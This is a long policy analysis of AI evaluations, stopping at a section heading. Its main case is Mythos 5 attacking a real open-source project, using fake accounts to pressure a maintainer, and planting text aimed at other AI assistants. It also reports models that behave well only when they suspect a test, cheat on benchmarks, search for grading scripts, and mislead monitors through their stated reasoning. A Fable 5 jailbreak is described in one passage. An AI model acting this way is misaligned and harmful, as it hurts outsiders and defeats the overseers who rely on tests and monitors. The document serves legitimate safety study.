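An advocate of precaution can fairly cite the 12-point gains and the failed audit as evidence that a model with a low score may still be dangerous. When testers make too little effort, scores come out too low, and on hacking tests scores were still rising with extra effort when the researchers stopped. But these results do not support the general claim that tests greatly understate what models can do, since scores on two of the five tests in the table barely changed.

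An opponent of test-based rules can use the same 12 points to argue that a legal threshold is arbitrary. If one developer allows its model 64,000 tokens and another allows five million, similar models could fall on opposite sides of the threshold. This supports Zoe Lofgren's complaint in 2024 that SB 1047 relied on standardised evaluations that did not exist. The argument is good against a law that sets only a score, but much weaker against one that also sets the token limit, the tools and the number of attempts, because developers would then have to test their models under the same conditions.

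Testers could settle much of the dispute for a particular model by repeating the test with more effort each time. McFadyen and colleagues treat a gain of less than one point per tenfold increase in computing power as a sign that a score is levelling off. If the model that scored 40 reached 46 with ten times the computing power and 46.5 with a hundred times, its score would be levelling off by that measure, and the official would have little reason to add another 25 points. If the scores were instead 40, 49 and 58, the lawyer could hardly claim that the model was safely below 60.

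A score that levels off is evidence only about the methods the testers used. McFadyen and colleagues used one fairly simple scaffold and warn that a better one might have produced gains where they found none. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms, is a harder problem because the model could get the same score however much effort the testers put in. To counter this, testers would also need to fine-tune the model on correct examples. In biology, someone would have to write correct examples of dangerous work, and nobody could write them for abilities beyond those of any human expert.

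Publishing how hard testers tried already has some official support. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, a post by the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that a network of government evaluators from countries including the United States, Japan and Kenya agrees that evaluators should describe the elicitation they used for each test. The EU's Code of Practice goes further and sets expectations for the elicitation itself. The network has not agreed on which methods to prioritise when money and time are short, or on how much detail evaluators can publish without helping others reproduce a dangerous ability.

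Disclosure can also conflict with a company's commercial interests. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR had a high level of access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers where they depended on redacted material. A token limit, a list of tools and a graph of scores against effort would usually reveal far less about how a company builds its models, so a regulator could require those even if other evidence stays confidential.

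## Does a model behave under test as it does in use?

Testers who suspect that a score understates a model's ability can give the model more time and better tools. Extra effort helps less when they are testing how a model behaves. Suppose a model in a simulated office has a chance to deceive its manager and does not take it. The developer can conclude that the model would be honest in a real office too only if the model cannot tell the two offices apart, or behaves the same way when it can.

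### How researchers detect evaluation awareness

The simplest method is to read what the model writes before it acts. Current models work through a problem in written notes, called a chain of thought, and researchers count how often the notes mention a test. In a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025) said that Apollo Research first saw a model mention this spontaneously with Claude Sonnet 3.7, in perhaps 1 or 2% of cases. In later work with OpenAI, the rate in an experimental model rose from 2% early in a long training run to 20.6% late in the run. The late version regularly searched its files for the script that would grade it.

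A model's notes reveal its awareness of a test only when it writes that awareness down. Hobbhahn asked, if a model mentions a test in 20% of runs, how far anyone can trust the other 80%.

Researchers can also ask the model directly whether it is in a test. O'Brien's policy paper *Evaluation Awareness* cites results from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) for Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. Someone who read only the model's notes would have concluded that awareness was falling. Direct questions may instead overstate awareness, because they suggest the idea of a test to a model that may not have considered it while working.

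The third method is a probe, a simple program that researchers train to recognise a pattern in a model's internal activity. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025), Nguyen and colleagues found that a probe could separate test prompts from real ones inside Meta's Llama 3.3 70B model, and that it correctly classified existing safety tests as tests. This shows that the model represents the difference internally, but not that the difference affects its behaviour.

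Developers now publish some of these findings in system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview put unspoken awareness at about 29%, according to an analysis by the website Failure First. In June, Anthropic described the rates for Claude Mythos 5 as significant. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists as a limitation that awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe". These rates come from different methods and tests, so they cannot show a trend.

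### What happens when awareness changes

Apollo examined whether a model's awareness of being tested affects its behaviour. Covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers deleted passages mentioning a test from the model's written reasoning and let it continue, and decreased when they inserted such passages into reasoning that had not mentioned a test. Anthropic suppressed internal features of Claude Sonnet 4.5 associated with fake or suspicious content, and the model then talked less about tests and misbehaved more. Hobbhahn cautioned that questions about cause and effect remained, but both results are what one would expect if the model behaved well partly because it suspected a test.

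A small experiment on a newer model found a larger effect. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a staged task with a tempting way to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt opened with an added line describing the task as part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same line lowered Fable 5.1's rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated on almost none of the blogger's other staged tasks, yet it did cheat on an ordinary programming benchmark that had exploitable flaws. Peralice spent a couple of days on the work and calls the findings very tentative.

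OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in production (real use). In the tests, an agent working on a long task ran into a warning, restriction or other obstacle. All six models did worse in the tests than in production. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed wrongly what the test was about.

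In a further experiment, telling the agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference to its results. Telling it the test's true objective shifted them substantially one way, and telling it a false objective shifted them the other way. A model's beliefs about what the testers want seem to matter most. For example, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might push past a warning that it would respect in real work. The result for Fable 5.2 also fits this explanation, because the line that reduced its cheating mentioned both that the task was a benchmark and what the benchmark measured.

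### The July incident and its replay

UK AISI's *Incident Report* states that on 28 July 2026, during a routine test of hacking ability, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. The institute had deliberately left the open internet available and switched off some safety filters. The models were asked to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that in 10 of 122 runs they also acted against outsiders, taking 19 such actions in all, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs.

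In the worst case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it. It also planted text meant to trick other AI coding assistants. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no real-world harm. Mythos 5 had called the people it was attacking "personas", as though the exercise's designers had invented them. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that the institute was still unsure in August how far the agent had believed it was in a fictional test.

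If Mythos 5 had made an honest mistake about where it was, correcting the mistake should have stopped the attack. The institute's follow-up, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), tested this in October. During a long job, a model periodically summarises its work and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 corrections, including that the maintainer was a real person, that the maintainer was outside the scope of the exercise, and that the model was on the live internet. They then let the model continue in a simulation with no internet connection.

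The corrections did not lower the attack rate. With all 16 in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs. But when the researchers stopped to ask, after about four corrections it correctly said, more often than not, that an attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. A test that only asked Mythos 5 about such attacks would have been badly misleading. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" had much more effect, but the model still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

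Järviniemi and colleagues think that Mythos 5 engaged in a form of "motivated reasoning", probably because its training had rewarded finishing tasks. They identified 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave for believing the maintainer was simulated, and found no clearly bad arguments for believing the maintainer was real. For instance, Mythos 5 often pointed out that the project contained an instruction file for Claude, but such a file is just as likely if a human programmer uses Claude. It also cited the date, 2026, as a sign that its environment was synthetic.

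The replay was a simulation, so Mythos 5 could have recognized this and attacked because nobody would be hurt. Its reasoning mentioned possible simulated tool results in only 9% of the runs that the researchers checked for this, so that explanation is unlikely to account for all 25 attacks.

### Why newer models look better

The institute also tested eight models on 100 invented hacking exercises, each beginning with a summary of failed attempts. The researchers recorded how often a model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, when it did not, the main grounds for holding back stated in its reasoning.

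| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
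| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did far better than Mythos 5 and were also far more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested. Mythos 5 raised that suspicion in only 2% of runs, but when researchers asked it afterwards, it identified the test's purpose in 45% of cases.

One explanation for the improvement is that Anthropic trained the bad behaviour out. Another is that the newer models have learned to recognise this sort of test and would behave worse in a situation they took to be real. The models' stated reasons support the first explanation, since they mostly said they declined because the attack was wrong, not because it was difficult. But a model that suspected a test of its conduct would give the same reasons. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts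 to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right. Järviniemi and colleagues say only that they cannot confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment.

Training a model to behave well can also make it more aware that it is being tested, so a rise in both good behaviour and awareness does not favour either reading. Hobbhahn reported that some alignment training at least doubled awareness, and that in one short training run awareness rose even after the researchers removed the examples that mentioned it.

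GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. A model that believes nothing is real may attack more freely, so Astra's 32% could overstate how often it would attack in use. However, the attacks went beyond its instructions. And in July Mythos 5 had said that real people were simulated, so a model that believes nobody can be hurt may still hurt someone.

### What 300 clean runs prove

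Opus 5.5 made no attempt in 300 runs. If a model fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 runs is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1%. The result therefore puts the failure rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. (Dividing three by the number of clean runs gives nearly the same answer.)

Even a 1% rate would mean 1,000 attacks if copies of a widely used agent met this kind of situation 100,000 times. Showing that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million clean runs. The 300 runs were also not fully independent, because the researchers used each of the 100 exercises three times. If the three runs of an exercise always ended the same way, the institute effectively had 100 trials, and the upper limit on the rate rises to about 3%.

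More runs would fix both of those problems, but the limit would still apply only to circumstances like those in the test. Suppose that Opus 5.5 recognised the test in 270 of its 300 runs and behaved well in those runs for that reason. Only the other 30 would be evidence of how it behaves when it does not recognise a test, and even if all 30 were clean, its failure rate in such cases could still be as high as about 10%. If it recognised the test every time, the experiment would set no limit on its failure rate in real use. The figure of 270 is invented, and nobody can replace it with a reliable one while models sometimes recognise a test without saying so.

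Circumstances can greatly affect a model's behavior even if the model is unaware that it is being tested. GPT-5.5 had a clean record over 500 runs, but mainly because it ran into practical obstacles, so the result might differ with an easier target. Mythos 5.1 tried to deliver malicious code in one of 300 runs, but it often continued the attack when started partway through the replay of the July incident. In another set of simulations, Anthropic found severely harmful actions in about 30% of Mythos 5.1's runs, according to eWeek.

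### What each side makes of awareness

Advocates of precaution conclude that clean test results cannot reassure anyone. The AI Security Institute partly agrees. When neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research, it called this encouraging but not sufficient, because it could not rule out that the models had behaved well because they knew they were being tested. Mythos 5 gives the advocates a better example. In June Anthropic judged that it behaved about as well in tests as Opus 4.8 and better than other developers' models, but within weeks the model was attacking a stranger's software project.

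This does not justify Kokotajlo's forecast to the Senate that behavioural tests will soon provide almost no evidence about how models act in new situations. Anthropic's June assessment also warned that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, which fairly describes what happened in July. Once the institute knew what to look for, it could reproduce the behaviour in simulation, and Mythos 5 rarely suspected that it was being tested. Behavioural tests can still find serious faults, but clean results deserve more suspicion when the model is more likely to recognise a test.

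Opponents of test-based rules can use the same findings to argue that no legislature should make a behavioural test a legal standard. If a law barred any model that attacked outsiders in more than 1% of a standard set of exercises, Opus 5.5 would pass, but nobody could tell whether it deserved to pass. A developer could comply by making its model behave better or by making it better at recognising the exercises, and the second might be cheaper. Under a 10% limit on cheating, Fable 5.2 would have passed or failed depending on one line in the prompt. Hsu and Arnesen's results also suggest that a model might fail the official test and still behave well for its users.

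This is a very strong argument against a pass mark, but a weaker one against a law that treats good and bad test results differently. Such a law could require a developer to investigate and explain any serious misbehaviour, while granting no exemption for a clean result. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model says it is in a simulation. A developer who thought the test had misled its model could respond with records of how the model behaves in production. Because the law would give no credit for good behaviour in tests, it would need some other basis for deciding which models to release.

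### What would settle it

One way to make tests harder to recognise is to build them from real work. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* describes tests based on data from the institute's own use of AI, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists simulations of deployment among the company's methods. Realistic tests are hard to build, partly because models can be wrong about the world. Hobbhahn described a test involving a successor to OpenAI's o4-mini. The model rejected the premise that anything called o4 or o5 existed, and Apollo had to rebuild the whole scenario around what the model would accept as plausible. Hobbhahn worried more that every such fix might make models' awareness of being tested less visible without making it less common.

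Deeper access for outside evaluators would help with that. A tester who can only send prompts and read replies sees neither the chain of thought nor the internal activity. The institute's follow-up depended on full access to the models' reasoning, and a few of its researchers could read unredacted transcripts under terms agreed with Anthropic. O'Brien wants CAISI, the US government's testing centre, to develop standards for secure access to models' internals, training information and developers' own test results, and suggests that Congress consider requiring such access. The need for deeper access is another specific reason for the embedded evaluations that Hobbhahn asked the Senate to require.

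With such access, evaluators could test the two readings of the newer models directly. They could suppress the internal features associated with suspicion, as Anthropic did with Sonnet 4.5, and run the 100 exercises again. If Opus 5.5 still made no attempts, the case that better training explains its behaviour would be much stronger. If its rate rose towards Mythos 5's 60%, awareness would be the more likely explanation. The evaluators would also have to suppress some unrelated features for comparison, since interfering with a model's internals might make it behave badly for other reasons. For now, the developer decides whether an outsider can run such an experiment. EWeek reported that Anthropic had kept its latest Claude model out of the institute's testing before release.

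The most direct check is to compare a model's behavior in tests with records of its use, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap between them. Searching millions of transcripts is feasible. After four incidents in which Claude reached the open internet during tests that were supposed to be offline, Anthropic scanned transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found those four incidents and no others as severe.

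As the July incident showed, a monitor that searches records by reading a model's reasoning can be misled by that reasoning. Anthropic concluded that its monitor would probably have missed one of its incidents, because the model's reasoning made the attack look legitimate. The institute found its incident through unusual data transfers, so a regulator who asks for deployment records should ask for logs of what agents did as well as what they wrote.

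## Do alarming scores overstate real danger?

The model scored 56% on the test, but the rival developer's lawyer complained that the questions might have been circulating online for months and that answering written questions is not laboratory work. If the questions leaked, the model may be less able than its score suggests. Even if the score is accurate, the model could be of little use to someone making a weapon. Regulators need to distinguish these problems because new questions would correct for a leak but would not make a written test any more like laboratory work.

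### Leaked answers in a coding test

SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, shows how researchers detect contamination. It has 500 problems, each based on a real bug in a public Python project. The model gets a description of the bug and the unrepaired code, and must write a fix that passes tests it cannot see. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 after experts had reviewed 1,699 candidate problems, with three reviewing each one. It became a standard measure of progress in coding, which OpenAI also tracks under its framework for severe risks.

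OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). One early sign of trouble was that GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter name that the problem description never mentioned. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from a later version of the software.

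OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every problem. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns of conversation to get a model to reveal what it had memorized. Another model rated the replies, and a further check made sure that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem's wording, for at least some problems. Google's model did so for one problem when given only the problem's ID.

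This method can show that a model has seen a problem, but not how much that raised its score. OpenAI found evidence that models do better on problems they have seen, but did not estimate the total effect. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 near-impossible problems from memory, they would account for 6.2 percentage points of its score. A model may also have learned something from an answer it cannot recite, so a clean result does not prove that a test is uncontaminated.

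The benchmark also had the opposite fault. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some hidden tests rejected working repairs that weren't written in one particular way, and others checked for features the description didn't mention. With about 82 flawed problems, a model that solved all the others without having seen any answers would score only about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%. Above 84%, further gains might well come from remembered answers rather than better programming.

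Leaked answers therefore raised scores while faulty tests lowered them, and the two errors may not cancel out for a given model. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended replacing it with SWE-bench Pro, which it found to be less contaminated but not free of contamination.

The surest way to prevent contamination is to test models on unpublished material. Anthropic did this with Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company, in a test where models had to predict how RNA sequences would function and design better ones. Claude Mythos Preview's average result was in the top quarter of results from 57 human specialists. Leaked answers cannot explain that result, so contamination can explain at most some of models' high scores in biology.

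### What a score can support

*Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) advises policymakers to ask exactly what someone is claiming about an AI system, what they tested, and whether the test supports the claim.

Salaudeen and colleagues' main example is GPQA, a set of 448 graduate-level science questions that experts with PhDs answer correctly only 65% of the time. A high score supports the claim that a model can answer difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It is weaker evidence of ability in specialised science in general, because the test covers only three fields and gives the model a list of answers to choose from. It gives very little support for the claim that the model can reason like a graduate student, although developers have cited it as evidence of this. They warn that such mistakes could lead to unnecessary restrictions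 on safe systems as well as false confidence in unsafe ones.

Tests of AI agents can also mislead in cruder ways. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten such benchmarks. Agents that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline booking tasks. Caban argues that errors multiply across the stages of a test. If a test loses 30% of its validity when someone writes the tasks, 20% when software simulates the users, and 25% in the grading, it keeps 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%. These percentages are illustrative, and the 42% does not indicate whether a score is too high or too low, so a regulator could not use it to correct one.

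For loss of human control, the problem is a lack of public scores. Caban cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the model capabilities listed under the EU's AI Act. Of the coverage relevant to the Act, 61.6% concerned models' tendency to make things up and 31.2% concerned reliable performance. None concerned abilities such as evading human oversight, self-replication or developing AI autonomously, so scores on these benchmarks don't show whether a model has them. Developers and government institutes test for some of these abilities with their own exercises.

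### The laboratory trial

Biology provides the best evidence on whether a high score means a model can help someone do harm. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about how to solve problems that arise in laboratory work. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a research review, the leading model in the original study scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own specialities scored 22.1%. In April 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 57.4% for Mythos Preview. These scores support the claim that models answer such questions better than virologists do, but a different kind of test is needed to show whether a model could help a novice do the laboratory work.

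The research organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial between June and August 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, report that it recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with no more than two weeks' practical experience of the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the companies' safety classifiers. The other 76 could use only the internet.

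Participants spent four hours a day for eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They were given goals but no instructions, so they had to work out which materials and methods to use. Three of their five tasks were the core steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus, in this case a harmless one. The people who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

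Four people in the model group completed all three core tasks (5.2%), compared with five in the internet group (6.6%), so two more successes would have put the model group ahead. The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The results are compatible with models cutting a novice's chance of success by three-quarters or multiplying it by more than two and a half.

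The interval is so wide because hardly anyone finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

### How both sides can quote it

An opponent of test-based rules can point out that the models in the trial produced no clear benefit, even though they included o3, which had beaten most virologists on troubleshooting questions. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 27% of the model group to succeed, but only four of its 77 members did. Chance is unlikely to explain so large a gap, since that result suggests a true rate of no more than about 13%.

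An advocate of precaution can reply that the same forecasters expected 12% of the internet group to succeed, so they were predicting that models would multiply the success rate by 2.25. That figure is inside the trial's confidence interval. The trial refuted their forecast of how many novices would succeed with a model, but not their forecast of how much a model would raise the success rate.

Both readings are accurate, and the choice between them depends partly on how many people might attempt an attack. Doubling a small chance of success could lead to many more successful attacks if thousands of people try, but might lead to none if only a handful do.

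The trial also found some signs that the models helped. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. That estimate deserves less weight than the main result because the researchers did not plan the analysis in advance. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* describes the findings as "not statistically significant" but suggesting "a positive trend", so each side can quote the part of the sentence that supports its position.

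The trial is also old by AI standards. Participants began with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and had GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. By December 2026, even the newest model they used was more than 15 months old.

### Clumsy hands or bad advice

Whether the trial's result still applies depends on why the models helped so little. Better models might not help much if novices failed because they lacked practical skill, but could help a lot if the problem was bad advice from the models.

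The original results seemed to favour the first explanation. In the DNA task, 56 people in the model group had apparently asked for the right materials, but only 12 succeeded. For *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They found that many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA and then used the wrong ones.

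| Stage of the DNA task | People in the model group |
|---|---|
| Joined the trial | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Among those who started with the right pieces and method, 41% (12 of 29) succeeded, about twice the 21% (12 of 56) implied by the original count. Choosing the pieces was a computer task, and the models had often got it wrong. Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect a new trial could find more uplift.

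This is good evidence that bad advice was part of the problem, though the 41% may be too optimistic. People who chose correctly may also have been better at laboratory work, and some of those who chose wrongly might have failed even with the right choice. Practical skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan did not succeed.

*The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) nevertheless argues that governments should not rely on inexperience to stop attackers, because the simplest route to misusing biology requires only basic laboratory skills. The three writers base this on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience. Their judgement deserves attention, but Active Site's novices found even the basic skills hard to learn in eight weeks. Jia and some of her co-authors work at SecureBio, as do some of the people who wrote the reanalysis.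 SecureBio also produces virology tests for AI models, so it has a professional interest in how people interpret the scores.

### Newer trials on paper

AI companies have since tested newer models, but mainly by asking people to write plans. Anthropic gave biologists with PhDs up to 16 hours to write instructions for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders checked for 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. Mythos Preview scored more than twice as well as experts on the virology test, but the 12 biologists who used it averaged 4.3 of these failures, and the best set of instructions had two.

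The trial was only partly reassuring. The biologists using Mythos Preview did significantly better than six who had only the internet. They also did better than ten who used the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 and averaged 6.6 failures. Anthropic had said it would consider an average below 1.8 failures notable. Later models could reach that level if they continue to improve, although even good instructions would still be difficult to carry out.

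In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), most of whom worked at Amazon, had non-experts write plans for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks. The participants had at most a limited background in the relevant science. Some used a model, while others used a search engine and other public tools. Specialists graded the plans without knowing which group had written them.

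The specialists sometimes rated the model-assisted instructions as highly as those of an experienced teacher with a PhD. But Gupta and colleagues confirmed a material improvement over public tools only for radiological weapons. A rule that restricted any model able to give expert instructions would therefore also restrict models that add no measurable danger.

Companies can also read too much into a weak result. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to plan the reconstruction of a dangerous virus, using either the company's Beam model or Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The sample was small, one participant was an outlier, and the findings were not statistically significant. Reflection nevertheless concluded that neither model offers novices "material bio uplift". Failing to find a significant difference between two models does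 not show that neither one helps. The company says it is in the early stages of running laboratory trials for more capable models.

### Harm that happens on a computer

Scores are a better guide when the real task is also on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems that involved no laboratory work. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with expert scores, novices with models beat experts who had only the internet.

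That interval begins almost exactly where Active Site's ends, but one ratio measures accuracy and the other measures finished laboratory work, so the gap between them isn't meaningful as a number. Still, the contrast suggests that models helped novices much more with problems on a screen than with living cells. Zhang and colleagues also found that models working alone often did better than novices who were using them, so some participants were evidently making poor use of good advice.

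The link between test scores and real danger is clearest in hacking, because hacking can be done entirely on a computer. A model that breaks into a practice network does much the same work as a real attacker. When a model finds a flaw in widely used software, the software's maintainers can check whether the flaw is real.

By 2026, evidence from outside the benchmarks matched the scores. Mythos had found real flaws in companies' software, and the July attacks on Hugging Face and an open-source project had reached real targets. Kapoor and Narayanan's change of mind about cyberattacks shows how quickly the case for discounting hacking scores can become outdated.

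A hacking score still measures ability better than it measures damage, since defenders may patch a flaw or block an attack in time. To estimate the damage, a regulator would need to know how many attacks succeeded, how many of those depended on AI, and how often defenders used AI to prevent other attacks.

High scores therefore overstate danger by different amounts for different harms, so no single correction would suit all of them. The overstatement is probably smallest for hacking. For biological weapons, scores greatly overstated how many novices could complete difficult laboratory work with help from mid-2025 models, but nobody has shown that the same is true of current models.

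### What would settle it

A larger laboratory trial with current models would do more to settle this question than another written test. If 6.6% of novices succeed without a model, researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling to 13.2%. That is roughly four times as many as Active Site had. Giving participants more time could reduce the number needed, because more of them would finish.

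Larger effects are easier to detect. In a post published by METR (2026), one of the trial's senior authors gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a future result that would matter for policy. About 80 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise of that size, so a trial like Active Site's could do it. The original trial cost $1.9 million, about as much as developing some major biology benchmarks. The author considers skilled staff the main shortage, since setting up and running the trial took four people more than a year.

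A new trial should also include people with some training. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* suggests that users with basic university-level biology may benefit more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Novices may also need longer to learn how to use the models. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the model group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model find the fault. But people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so encouraging participants to ask more questions might not help.

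Even a clear result would not establish how much laboratory skill translates into actual harm. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* asked what it would mean if a repeat of the trial found that models made novices five times as successful. Forecasters associated that result with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. Their estimate is a judgement, not a measurement, but it shows why a regulator should not treat a fivefold gain in the laboratory as a fivefold increase in danger.

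The METR post proposes running such trials about twice a year, with quicker tests of each new model in between. Four leading models came out while Active Site's trial was under way, so a trial for every release would be impractical. The proposal relies on companies being able to strengthen their safeguards if a trial later finds more danger than expected, so it would not work for openly published models.

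## Two disputed episodes of 2026: the Fable 5 order and the Hugging Face breach

In June 2026 the US government, acting on thin evidence, forced a leading AI model off the market because of a reported jailbreak. A month later, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems. OpenAI did not realise this for about a week, and the harm occurred before any outside evaluator had evidence to examine.

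### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same underlying model, on 9 June. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a few trusted organisations, which used it to find and fix flaws in software. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Anthropic relied mainly on classifiers to keep users from accessing its hacking skills. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set these classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones would get through.

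Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way past the safeguards and told Anthropic. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on Thursday 11 June during a call about something else with White House officials, and they sent him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. Jassy told Bessent about the jailbreak, but added that the hacking abilities of every leading model worried him.

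At 1 p.m. on Friday, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Shortly after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national. American export rules treat giving a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, and by 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone.

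On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and federal agencies (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

### What the evidence was

Lutnick gave no details of the danger in his letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published that night, officials had described the jailbreak only verbally. Anthropic had separately read a report that it believed was the basis for the order. The technique was essentially to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. The model identified several vulnerabilities this way, and in one case wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

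Anthropic spent the following two weeks testing other models on the same material. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack.

Amazon had therefore shown that someone could get past Fable 5's safeguards for one kind of request, but not that this gave an attacker anything new. By the standard of marginal risk, the finding was close to harmless.

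But most of the public evidence for that conclusion comes from Anthropic, which had a lot to lose. Katie Moussouris, head of the security company Luta Security, thought the government's response was "way out of line" with Amazon's report, but she got the report from Anthropic. However, anyone with the report can easily check the comparison with weaker models by running the same requests on Haiku 4.5.

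### The government's account

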